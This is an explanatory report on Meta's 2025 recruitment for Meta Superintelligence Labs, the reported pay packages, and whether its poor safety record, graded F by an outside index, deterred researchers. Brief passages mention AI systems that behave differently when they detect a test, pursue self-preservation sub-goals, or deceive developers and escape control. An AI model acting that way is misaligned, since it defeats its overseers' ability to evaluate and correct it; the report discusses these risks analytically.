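# Meta's 2025 superintelligence hiring and whether its safety record deterred researchers

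## Whom did Meta recruit in 2025, and what did it offer?

In the summer of 2025 Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple and other companies. Journalists reported pay packages of $100 million, $200 million and $300 million. Meta is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and on 30 June it announced a new division for this work, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). "Superintelligence" is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

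Some people concerned with AI safety argue that companies have a reason to handle the risks of their models carefully, because careless companies will struggle to attract good researchers. Meta's hiring spree is a chance to check whether its safety record (its tests, safeguards, published policies and incidents) put researchers off, and whether Meta changed its practice as a result.

The evidence is imperfect because most of the published figures come from anonymous sources, leaked meetings and executives who stood to gain from making the numbers look high or low.

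### Why Meta was hiring

Meta had fallen behind in AI. Its main models are the Llama family of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The fourth generation, Llama 4, disappointed people inside and outside the company when it came out in April 2025. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, relays a report by The Information that Meta delayed Llama 4 at least twice because it did poorly on technical benchmarks and in conversation. After the release, experts noticed that the version on LMArena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, differed from the publicly released version. They suspected that Meta had tuned the leaderboard version to score well.

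The largest model in the family, Behemoth, was also late. According to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors*, Bloomberg reported that Meta postponed it because it improved too little on earlier versions, and that dissatisfaction with Llama 4 led Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, to start building a new team. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Fortune described this as one way Meta had fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

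Meta was also losing AI staff. At the start of April 2025, Fortune published an Associated Press story saying that the head of Meta's AI research division was stepping down, and several important Llama researchers had already left for competitors. Some of the hiring that followed therefore replaced people who had left. Jackson adds that Meta's poor reputation in AI had made recruitment harder. She mentions inappropriate conversations by its chatbots and lawsuits over training data, but does not name a researcher who turned Meta down for either reason.

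Meta's advertising income was more than $40 billion a quarter, according to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025), and Zuckerberg planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion in 2025, largely on AI data centres.

Meta's first big move was a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a San Francisco company that labels and prepares data for training AI models. Scale announced the deal on 12 June, and Meta reportedly received 49 percent of the company in non-voting shares. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, left to lead Meta's new team. Wang was an entrepreneur, not a researcher, and ARY News' *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO* describes his appointment as a bet that a good business leader could turn Meta's AI work around.

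The deal gave Meta a large share of Scale, which it valued at $29 billion, about double the company's earlier valuation. Few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to move with Wang, and Meta said the two companies would also deepen their work on producing training data, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Fortune (2025) was therefore only partly right to call the deal the world's most expensive "acqui-hire", which means buying a company mainly to get its people. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much of the $14.3 billion Meta paid to recruit Wang, and it would be a mistake to treat the whole sum as his pay.

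### From the first reports to the August freeze

The plan became public on 10 June 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg was personally assembling a group of about 50 people. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* recounts that he was inviting researchers and engineers to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe to discuss offers. He chose candidates partly by reading research papers and picking out the most-cited authors. Meta executives shared names around the clock in a WhatsApp chat called "Recruiting Party".

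Meta also tried to buy Perplexity, an AI search company, and Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Both turned it down, but Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, then joined Meta.

On 25 June The Wall Street Journal reported that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, were joining Meta. The next day TechCrunch reported that Trapit Bansal, an OpenAI researcher since 2022, was joining too. On 27 June Meta signed four more people from OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren.

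On 30 June Zuckerberg sent staff the memo that created MSL. MSL brought together nearly all of Meta's AI work: the teams that build Llama, the product teams, the older research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), and a new lab that would develop the next generation of models and try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Wang became chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, co-led MSL with him, overseeing products and applied research.

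Recruiting continued through July. Meta confirmed on 7 July that it had hired Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models team. Later that month, Zuckerberg made Zhao, one of the June recruits from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new group (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). Meta ended the hiring spree in August by freezing hiring in its AI division.

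### Who joined

Zuckerberg named eleven new researchers and engineers in the memo, besides Wang and Friedman. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a small company that works on AI voices and hardware. The table lists them by last employer, along with people Zuckerberg left out or hired later.

| Last employer | Named in the memo of 30 June | Left out of the memo, or hired later |
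|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai, Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | |
| Sesame | Johan Schalkwyk | |
| Apple | | Ruoming Pang, Mark Lee |
| Another AI company, after Apple | | Tom Gunter |

Wei and Chung had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepLearning.AI's review of 2025. Lee and Gunter followed Pang. Lee had been Pang's first major hire at Apple, and Gunter was one of the most experienced engineers on the team (The Decoder, 2025). The table is incomplete because it includes only people whom Meta announced or reporters traced.

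Press counts differ for minor reasons. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI article, gives at least 16 hires, ten of them from OpenAI, and lists Schalkwyk under Google because he had been a senior engineer there before Sesame. Listing recruits by their last employer can also leave out important earlier jobs. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai had joined OpenAI from Google DeepMind only in December 2024, about six months before they left. Chang and Yu had also worked at Google. Pobar, the only recruit from Anthropic on the list, had previously spent eleven years at Meta.

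Jones (2025), in *Meta’s new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*, highlights the recruits' expertise in image generation, perception, synthetic data (training material that AI models produce) and reasoning. She concludes that Meta wanted models that handle voice and images and can reason, to compete with OpenAI's products. Zuckerberg's memo similarly describes the eleven recruits in one line each, crediting them with building particular models, with stages of training, or with making models run efficiently. He does not credit any of them with work on safety, or mention safety or risk elsewhere in the memo. Meta was recruiting people who make models more capable, and they may react to its safety record differently from researchers who study AI risk.

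The recruits were also very few compared with Meta's headcount of 75,945 on 30 June (Meta, 2025). Even if Meta's reputation deterred a large share of the world's AI researchers, Zuckerberg could still have found enough willing candidates to fill a group of 50.

### What Meta reportedly offered

Meta offered candidates more than money. Zuckerberg told them that Meta's advertising revenue meant it didn't have to raise money from investors, and that it would build data centres on a scale few others could match. This appeals to researchers because computing power limits what they can try. He also had desks at headquarters moved so that the new team could sit near his office, and in the memo he promised a small, "talent-dense" group.

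Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, started the public argument about pay in mid-June on his brother Jack's podcast. He said that Meta had made giant offers to many people on his team, with "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year", and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. News outlets around the world reported the claim, including BBC News in *OpenAI boss*. Reuters could not verify it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Sam Altman says Meta offered $100 million bonuses to OpenAI employees* (2025).

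Altman had an interest in citing a very high figure, because it could help him keep his staff. One commenter on X suggested that he had named the figure so that anyone with a smaller offer from Meta would feel underpaid. Beyer, who was about to leave for Meta, replied that it had been "a brilliant move".

Beyer also denied that he, Kolesnikov and Zhai were getting $100 million each, calling the story "fake news" (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*). He witnessed one negotiation first-hand, so his statement is good evidence about the Zurich three, but not about what Meta offered anyone else.

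Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded to Altman on 26 June at a company meeting whose contents reached The Verge. He called Altman dishonest for suggesting that every recruit got such an offer, and told staff that the market was hot but "not that hot". His remarks read more like a correction than the refutation described in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025). Bosworth granted that Meta was filling a small number of leadership posts at a premium, but said the $100 million was a sum of "all these different things", not a sign-on bonus. WIRED later reported that he had told employees outright that some new hires had received offers of $100 million in total pay. He too had his audience to consider, since most of the people listening earned a tiny fraction of that.

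In *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler compared what Altman had said with press reports. A week before the podcast, The New York Times had reported packages of seven to nine figures for dozens of researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported "$100 million packages" for some people. The Information described offers of eight figures ($10 million to $99 million) a year in shares, plus an eight-figure cash signing bonus. Siegler concluded that a select few had packages above $100 million, and that Altman or someone he had spoken to had probably confused the signing bonus with the total package. He also noted that a $100 million cash bonus would be a strange thing for an employer to agree to, because the recruit could take the money and leave.

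At the start of July, WIRED reported larger offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and said that at least ten such offers had gone to OpenAI staff. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called statements of this kind false and said that others had misrepresented Meta's pay packages "all over the place". heise online's *Meta courts OpenAI employees* relays WIRED's account that nobody who had received a $300 million offer had yet accepted one.

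Pang did take the job. On 9 July Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, put his package at more than $200 million over several years. Apple did not try to match it, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*. Meta confirmed the hire, but the figure comes from Bloomberg's sources.

The best-supported claim is that Meta offered a small number of people packages of around $100 million or more. Several publications reported this, citing people with knowledge of the offers, and Bosworth partly conceded it in his denial. The claim of a $100 million signing bonus rests on little more than Altman's word. WIRED's $300 million figure is based on several sources with direct knowledge of the offers, but it comes from a single outlet, and Meta flatly denied it.

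Even by the cautious account, Meta's offers were far above the going rate. The Financial Times reported that AI engineers typically earned between $3 million and $7 million a year, with some key people earning $10 million. Meta's median employee received $417,400 in 2024, and its best-paid executive, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million. A package of $100 million over four years would pay a researcher about as much each year as Olivan received. Meta could afford these sums. Ten packages of $300 million each over four years would cost $750 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the $64 billion to $72 billion that Zuckerberg planned to spend in 2025.

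### How one contract can produce many headlines

Bloomberg described contracts at MSL as combining a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. A **signing bonus** is money the employer pays a recruit for joining. At Meta it could also make up for what a recruit gave up, since people who quit a startup often forfeit valuable shares in it. **Total pay** is everything the contract could pay over its full length.

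Much of that total is only promised. Promised shares become the employee's own on a **vesting** schedule, and someone who leaves early loses any that have not vested. Vesting usually takes four years in the industry, and some of Meta's grants may take longer. Some shares also carry **performance conditions**, which means the employee receives them only if the employee, team or company meets a target. Pang's full payout depended on milestones and on his staying at Meta, according to MacRumors (2025). Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* says that most of his pay was tied to share-price targets and years of service.

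An invented contract shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that Meta hires a researcher for four years. It pays her $18 million in cash when she joins and a salary of $500,000 a year. It also promises her shares that are worth $80 million on the day she signs, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each year. Half of each year's batch depends on a performance target. A journalist could truthfully report any of these sums:

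| What the journalist describes | Sum |
|---|---|
| The signing bonus | $18 million |
| All the cash over four years | $20 million |
| Average pay per year, if she meets every target | $25 million |
| Pay in the first year, if she meets the target | $38.5 million |
| Total pay if she stays four years and misses every target | $60 million |
| Total pay at the share price on the day she signed | $100 million |
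| Total pay if the share price rises by half before any shares vest | $140 million |

A recruit on these terms could truthfully deny receiving a $100 million signing bonus, even though a rival could accurately say that Meta had offered her $100 million. If she had to give up $15 million of shares at her old company to move, most of her signing bonus would only replace them.

Actual pay can also be quoted either by the year or as a multi-year total. Siegler points out that Bosworth himself earns just under $24 million a year, nearly all of it in shares that vest over four years, which comes to almost $100 million over that period. Both figures fairly describe his pay. The reported figure for Pang changed in a similar way within a few days. AppleInsider recalls that the first reports gave tens of millions of dollars a year, and Bloomberg then reported a total of more than $200 million. TweakTown's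 *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* called the entire package a bonus in its headline, then listed the salary and shares that made up the same $200 million.

Reports disagree about how the shares in Meta's offers vest. WIRED's sources said that the largest offers included shares that vest immediately, according to The Decoder (2025), while Bloomberg's sources described shares that depend on performance and years of service. Both accounts could be right about different people. The difference matters because a recruit whose shares vest immediately can leave after a year with most of the money, while one on a long vesting schedule has a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they think of the company.

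### What nobody has published

No MSL researcher's contract is public. Bosworth's pay is public because he is an officer of a listed company, but that disclosure does not extend to researchers, however much they earn. In its second-quarter 2025 results, Meta named employee compensation as the second-largest driver of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, and pointed to a full year of pay for the AI staff it had hired in 2025. It gave no dollar figure, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift.

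Meta has not said how many offers it made either. The best-known number is "more than 45" at OpenAI, but The New York Times used it in two ways within a day. It reported in one article that Meta had made more than 45 offers to OpenAI researchers, and in another that Meta had contacted more than 45 researchers, some of whom received formal offers.

Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate without knowing how many of the people Meta approached received firm offers. Ten people are known to have left OpenAI for Meta by early July. If Meta made firm offers to 45, roughly one in five accepted, which would suggest widespread reluctance. If it approached 45 but made firm offers to only 15, two in three accepted, which would suggest that Meta was an attractive employer. Even a reliable rate would not explain why people refused. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup, also turned Meta down.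 Those who refused may have been put off by Meta's safety record or its prospects, or may have liked the jobs they had.

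## How could a weak safety record cost a company its researchers?

**Talent-market pressure** is pressure on a company that arises when its conduct makes skilled people less willing to join or stay. Anyone who expects it to make AI companies more careful is relying on six things at once:

1. Researchers learn what the company has done, or failed to do, about the risks of its models.
2. Enough of them care.
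3. Those who care have other good jobs open to them.
4. They refuse the company's offers, or leave.
5. The company cannot replace them or buy them back with higher pay.
6. Its managers realise that safety was the reason, and change how the company behaves.

A company can lose many researchers over safety without changing how it operates if it hires others or blames the losses on something else.

### Do researchers know about safety records, and do they care?

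Researchers act on a company's reputation, which may differ from its record. Meta's reputation among them was poor well before 2025. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in the autumn of 2019 who had published at one of two leading AI conferences. The survey asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Facebook, as Meta was then called, came last among the American technology companies, while OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft did relatively well.

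That result is suggestive, but the question was about the public interest in general, and Facebook had recently been through a series of privacy scandals. Respondents may have known nothing about how it tested its models. Facebook still ran a large and respected AI research lab at the time, despite their distrust.

Most researchers do say that safety matters. In the same survey, 68 percent wanted the field to give it higher priority. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 77 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent of the same experts agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least roughly one in five must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned requires no sacrifice, and it's a poor guide to who would turn down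 a job.

Many of Field's respondents also lacked the background to judge a company's safety work. About 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

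Safety researchers know the most about these ideas, and Meta was mainly recruiting other people. In Field's survey, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, while people working in industry rated it at 3.57, which leans toward agreement. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about 18 respondents worked in industry and only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied. Still, the gap suggests that a weak safety record may deter the engineers who build models less than the people who study their risks.

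Evidence about what researchers do is thinner. In the 2019 survey, 31 percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. That is an extreme case, and people don't always do what they tell a survey. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a small British survey about past behaviour, in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. So some AI workers do act on their principles, although "harm to society" covers far more than weak safety testing.

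### Refusing, leaving and pressing from inside

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", leaving an organisation, and "voice", staying and trying to change it. Belfield applies the distinction to AI workers. In Meta's case, it helps to divide exit into leaving and refusing to join, which are very different.

A researcher who refuses an offer keeps her present job and gives up only the extra pay, so refusal is the easiest way to act on a concern about safety. It is also the easiest for a company to ignore, because recruiters expect most approaches to fail and a candidate who says "the timing isn't right" doesn't reveal whether safety was a concern.

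Quitting costs a researcher more than turning down an offer, because people who quit lose any shares that have not vested. It also does more damage to the company, which loses somebody who knows its systems, and colleagues notice the departure. But people who leave often can't explain why. Belfield points out that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which can keep people quiet even after they have gone.

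Staff who press for change from inside can make specific demands, such as cancelling a contract. But they need many colleagues to join them, and few technology workers belong to unions. Their leverage also depends on being able to leave, because managers have more reason to listen to people who could find equally good work elsewhere.

AI researchers could usually find work elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers were in short supply and should "vote with their feet". The people Meta approached in 2025 were in an even better position, because most already had well-paid jobs at its competitors. A lack of alternatives therefore cannot explain why someone with a secure post at OpenAI accepted Meta's offer.

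### Can the company do without them?

Even widespread reluctance may leave a company with enough people to hire. Suppose it has 50 posts to fill and 1,000 researchers could do the work. Of these, 700 know about its poor safety record, and 350 of those mind. If 210 of the 350 like their current jobs enough to refuse any offer, the company still has 790 candidates.

Now suppose the company wants ten people who have led the training of a frontier model, and only 40 such people exist. At the same rates, about eight of them are out of reach. If a quarter of the remaining 32 would move for the pay on offer, the company gets eight people instead of the ten it would have got with a better reputation. It can do without the other two or raise its offer until two more accept. These numbers are invented, but they show why talent-market pressure should be strongest over a few people with rare experience,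 and why its main effect on a rich company may be higher pay (which economists call a "compensating differential").

Researchers' bargaining power depends on how scarce they are. Belfield expected universities to train more AI specialists, which would weaken researchers' position unless demand kept up. In 2018, according to a New York Times report that Belfield quotes, top names in AI could already receive millions of dollars a year. By 2025, Meta was offering a few people packages of around $100 million or more. Even spread over four years, such offers suggest that demand for the best-known researchers had kept up, though they are weak evidence of demand for ordinary AI engineers.

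A newer argument is that AI will end the shortage of researchers. A threat to leave works only if the departure would cause a problem the company can't solve another way, and fewer departures will do so as AI systems do more of the research. Some people making this argument in 2026 think safety researchers will be scarce for less than two more years.

One objection is that safety researchers may have little power of their own even now, and that companies fund safety work partly to please a second group, the researchers who make models more capable. If so, what matters is when AI can replace the second group. Another objection is that companies will still need people to check AI systems, particularly systems that behave differently when they detect a test. Companies were competing fiercely for researchers in the summer of 2025, so if pressure from the talent market failed to change Meta then,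 automation was not the reason.

### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the best-known theory of how competition for staff could make AI safer. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example and its competitors feel they have to follow. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he illustrates it with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic worked on this for years without any commercial use for it. The work attracted recruits, and Amodei told them, "The other places you didn't go, tell them why you came here." Soon, he says, other companies had interpretability teams too.

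The instruction is sensible because companies rarely learn why people turn them down. If enough recruits follow it, a competitor's managers will learn why recruits reject their offers.

It is harder to tell whether competitors took up interpretability because of hiring. Amodei himself also says that some companies found the work inspiring and that others didn't want to look irresponsible. He has an interest in the hiring theory too, because researchers have more reason to join Anthropic if they believe that doing so will improve its competitors as well.

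Interpretability research is also fairly easy to copy. A company can set up a small team without delaying a product, and may learn something useful from it. Holding back a finished model because of its risks would cost far more, and a competitor's success in attracting interpretability researchers gives managers little reason to do so.

Amodei makes a similar claim about safety policies in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy committing it to stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and he says the other companies all followed within a few months. Meta, however, published its framework more than a year after Anthropic's. The British government was also asking developers for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, so competition for staff was at most one of the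 reasons companies published them.

Amodei accepts that Anthropic loses its advantage whenever a competitor copies it, and says it must then find a new one. This points to a weakness in the theory, because once several companies have similar teams and policies, researchers will find it hard to tell which is really more careful, and a company that has done the minimum may get as much credit as one that has done much more.

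### Staying away from every developer

Some contributors to effective altruism forums, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers, go much further than Amodei. They argue that nobody who worries about AI risk should work for any frontier developer, including Anthropic. Critics have also asked 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, to stop listing jobs at AI companies.

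The critics argue that these companies mainly produce more capable models, and that safety research done there tends to help them do so. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots good enough to sell. The critics also doubt that one employee can steer a company against its commercial interests, and would rather talented people went into policy or independent research.

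Other people on the same forums reply that worried employees can influence their colleagues and raise the alarm if a company does something reckless. They also argue that if everyone who is worried stays away, less worried people will take the jobs. This is a serious objection to a boycott by a few conscientious people, whom a company can easily replace, but a weaker one to a boycott by most of the field.

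Amodei's strategy requires safety-minded researchers to move to a more careful developer, while the forum critics want them to leave frontier development altogether. Meta's hiring provides little evidence about the critics' strategy, because everyone the company recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had already chosen to work for a frontier developer. These researchers either hadn't heard the advice to avoid such companies or weren't convinced by it.

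### What happened in 2018, 2023 and 2024

People who believe in researchers' power often point to Google in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to classify objects in drone video. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report* (Volume 6, February 2022), workers leaked information about the project to the media, then signed an open letter after the news broke in March. Some 3,000 employees had signed by April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract.

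This was a success for employees. They had a simple demand that Google could meet by a fixed date, and the press was covering the story. Even so, they had to start again within months, when news broke of Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. Two employees complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025, Google removed the promise on weapons from its principles. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, still sees AI workers as an important check on companies, because governments often have reasons to protect powerful firms. But Reis also notes that worker resistance seems to have lessened in recent years.

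The clearest case of researchers' power is OpenAI in November 2023, though it is an awkward example for people who want that power to serve safety. The board dismissed Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. OpenAI could not have replaced them. Altman returned within a week, most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and he was still running the company when Meta recruited there in 2025.

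The staff were defending Altman, their chief executive, against directors whose complaints included safety. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Two members of the new board replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming". Whoever was right, the episode shows that employees can force a company to do what they want, and that they may not want more caution.

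Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety in May 2024, saying it had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had co-led the company's "superalignment" team, whose task was to find ways of controlling future AI systems far more powerful than today's. Within weeks he was doing almost the same job at Anthropic. Lazzaro took the move as a sign that safety might become increasingly important in the competition for staff.

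Leike's departure led to few visible changes of the kind he wanted. OpenAI had never given his team the resources it had promised, and it disbanded the team after he and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, resigned. The board did set up a safety and security committee later that month, but OpenAI was also facing bad press then over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. In October OpenAI closed another group, which had advised on preparing for highly capable AI. The main result of Leike's move was that an experienced safety researcher went from OpenAI to Anthropic.

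Anthropic began in a similar way, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they left because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking the technology's dangers seriously enough. They were also more convinced than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, he told Fortune in 2023. Their new company competed with OpenAI and gave researchers another place to work.

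In all of these cases, the people who acted already worked for the company. The nearest precedent for refusing to join a company is a boycott of a South Korean university, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. In April 2018, Belfield reports, 50 researchers jointly announced that they would not collaborate with any part of the university, saying they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon stated that it would not work on such weapons.

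### What the theory predicts for Meta

If Meta's safety record deterred enough researchers to affect the company, five things should have happened, though each could also have happened for other reasons.

| Prediction | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People who refused Meta's offers cited safety | Researchers knew about Meta's record and acted on it | Safety is a respectable reason to give in public for a refusal made on other grounds |
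| Companies with stronger safety reputations lost fewer people to Meta | Researchers compared employers on safety | Meta approached fewer of their staff, or their shares were rising faster |
| Meta paid more than a company with a better reputation would have paid for the same people | Researchers cared, but money could persuade them | Llama 4 had disappointed, and recruits were giving up valuable shares |
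| Recruits left early over safety | Money brought people in but did not settle their doubts | They disliked their managers or had better offers |
| Meta improved its safety practice in order to hire | Managers saw the problem and acted on it | New laws, lawsuits or bad publicity |

If Meta offered enough to overcome people's objections to its safety record, few would refuse, and their reluctance would show up only in higher pay. A short list of refusals is therefore weak evidence that nobody minded. High pay also doesn't mean that Meta had any reason to change, because a company that can solve its hiring problem with money may prefer that to delaying a model or accepting outside scrutiny.

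The last prediction matters most to anyone concerned about the risk from AI. Many researchers could refuse to join Meta, and its reputation could hurt the company badly, without its models becoming any safer.

### Why the evidence will be hard to read

To measure the effect of a safety record properly, an economist would randomly assign researchers to receive identical offers from one of two fictional companies that differed only in their safety records, but Meta's hiring had none of these controls.

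Meta chose whom to approach, so if it hired seven people from one company and one from another, it may simply have wanted more people from the first. Nobody can rule that out without the offer counts, which are unpublished.

Refusals are also harder to see than acceptances. Meta announced many of its recruits, but the public learns of refusals only when somebody talks to a journalist or an executive boasts about keeping staff. Such executives would rather credit their company's mission than the pay rise they gave somebody to stay. Researchers who did object to Meta's safety record may have kept quiet to avoid offending a company they might want to work for later. The first problem would exaggerate how much the safety record mattered and the second would understate it, and there's no way to know which is larger.

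Researchers could also have turned Meta down for reasons other than its safety record. They could have doubted that Meta would catch up after Llama 4, disliked its social media business, or expected their shares in a startup to be worth more than Meta's offer. They could also have felt **mission pull**, an attachment to their current employer's mission. Amodei has described a shared sense of purpose as a "superpower" that can outweigh almost any disadvantage a company has. At Anthropic that purpose is largely safety, so mission pull is very hard to separate from concern about Meta's safety record. A researcher who stayed at Anthropic out of loyalty to its mission may never have considered Meta's record.

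Nobody seems to have organised a campaign to dissuade Meta's recruits. Press coverage of the hiring mentions none, and Reis, writing about AI workers' activism in November 2025, doesn't describe one. The forum posts urging people to avoid AI companies addressed job-seekers in general. Unlike the Korean university that researchers boycotted, Meta faced no public list of names and no demand that it could meet. The episode can therefore show only how Meta's reputation affected people who were making up their own minds.

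## How weak was Meta's safety record when it made the offers?

When news broke in June 2025 that the company was recruiting for a new AI team, Meta already had a public safety grade of F, the lowest of six developers. OpenAI, where most of the known recruits worked, had a D+.

### An F in December 2024

The grade comes from the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on six developers from May to November 2024 and sorted it into six subjects, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the institute averaged their grades. The experts graded against fixed standards, so every company could have done well, but none got better than a C.

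Meta scored 0.65, just behind Elon Musk's xAI on 0.75. It got an F for safety frameworks because it hadn't published a **frontier safety framework**, a policy setting out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All six companies had promised to write one when they signed commitments linked to an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so.

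Meta got another F for "existential safety", which covers how a company plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It had published neither a plan nor technical research on the problem.

Meta scored zero for transparency and communication, partly because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed concerns about extreme risks from AI. It was also the only American company in the index with no senior figure supporting an open letter on these risks from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The experts also criticised Meta for lobbying against AI safety laws, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind had lobbied against such laws too.

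Meta did better on risk assessment, with a D+, because it had tested Llama 3.1, then its flagship model, for dangerous capabilities. In one experiment, 62 volunteers from inside the company attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet and another with the model's help. In another, pairs of people spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without, and specialists judged their plans. The institute's staff pointed out that Meta didn't mention removing the model's safeguards first when it described these experiments, an essential step for a model that anyone can download and alter.

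The index was easy to find. The Future of Life Institute lists Fortune, CNBC and France 24 among the outlets that covered it, but nobody knows how many of the people Meta approached had read the index.

### The promises of February 2025

Meta published a framework on 3 February 2025, four months before the recruiting drive became public. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) sorted models into three levels of risk:

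| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta promised |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Make possible an attack that would not happen without it, in a way Meta cannot prevent | Stop development |
| High | Help attackers significantly, without making such an attack possible | Keep the model inside a core research team |
| Moderate | Give attackers no significant help | Release the model |

Meta applied these levels to six possible catastrophes. Three involve hacking or fraud, such as a model that breaks into a well-protected corporate network by itself, and three involve chemical or biological weapons.

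Meta set a high threshold for its promise to stop development. A model reaches the critical level only if it "uniquely" enables an attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without that particular model. Meta also measures how much a model helps attackers by comparing attackers who use it with people who have only existing tools, including existing AI models. If a competitor's model already gave amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon, Meta could release an equally dangerous model and truthfully report that it added nothing significant.

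Meta can also revise its scenarios after a model has carried one out. It promises to pause development in that case and check whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and can move the model down to the high level. The argument for this is reasonable, because a real attack takes many steps and a model may help with only one. But Meta makes the judgement itself, after it has spent the money on training.

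The framework has no fixed list of tests and no numerical thresholds. Meta said the science of testing AI models was too immature to support them, so senior managers make the final assessment with advice from experts.

The experts who graded companies for the institute in 2025 had similar complaints about every developer's framework. They thought the frameworks covered too few risks and gave outsiders too little power to check compliance. They also thought no company had clearly defined what would make it pause. Meta, for example, set no threshold for a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control. The experts did praise Meta's plans for monitoring its models and for working out how attackers might use them.

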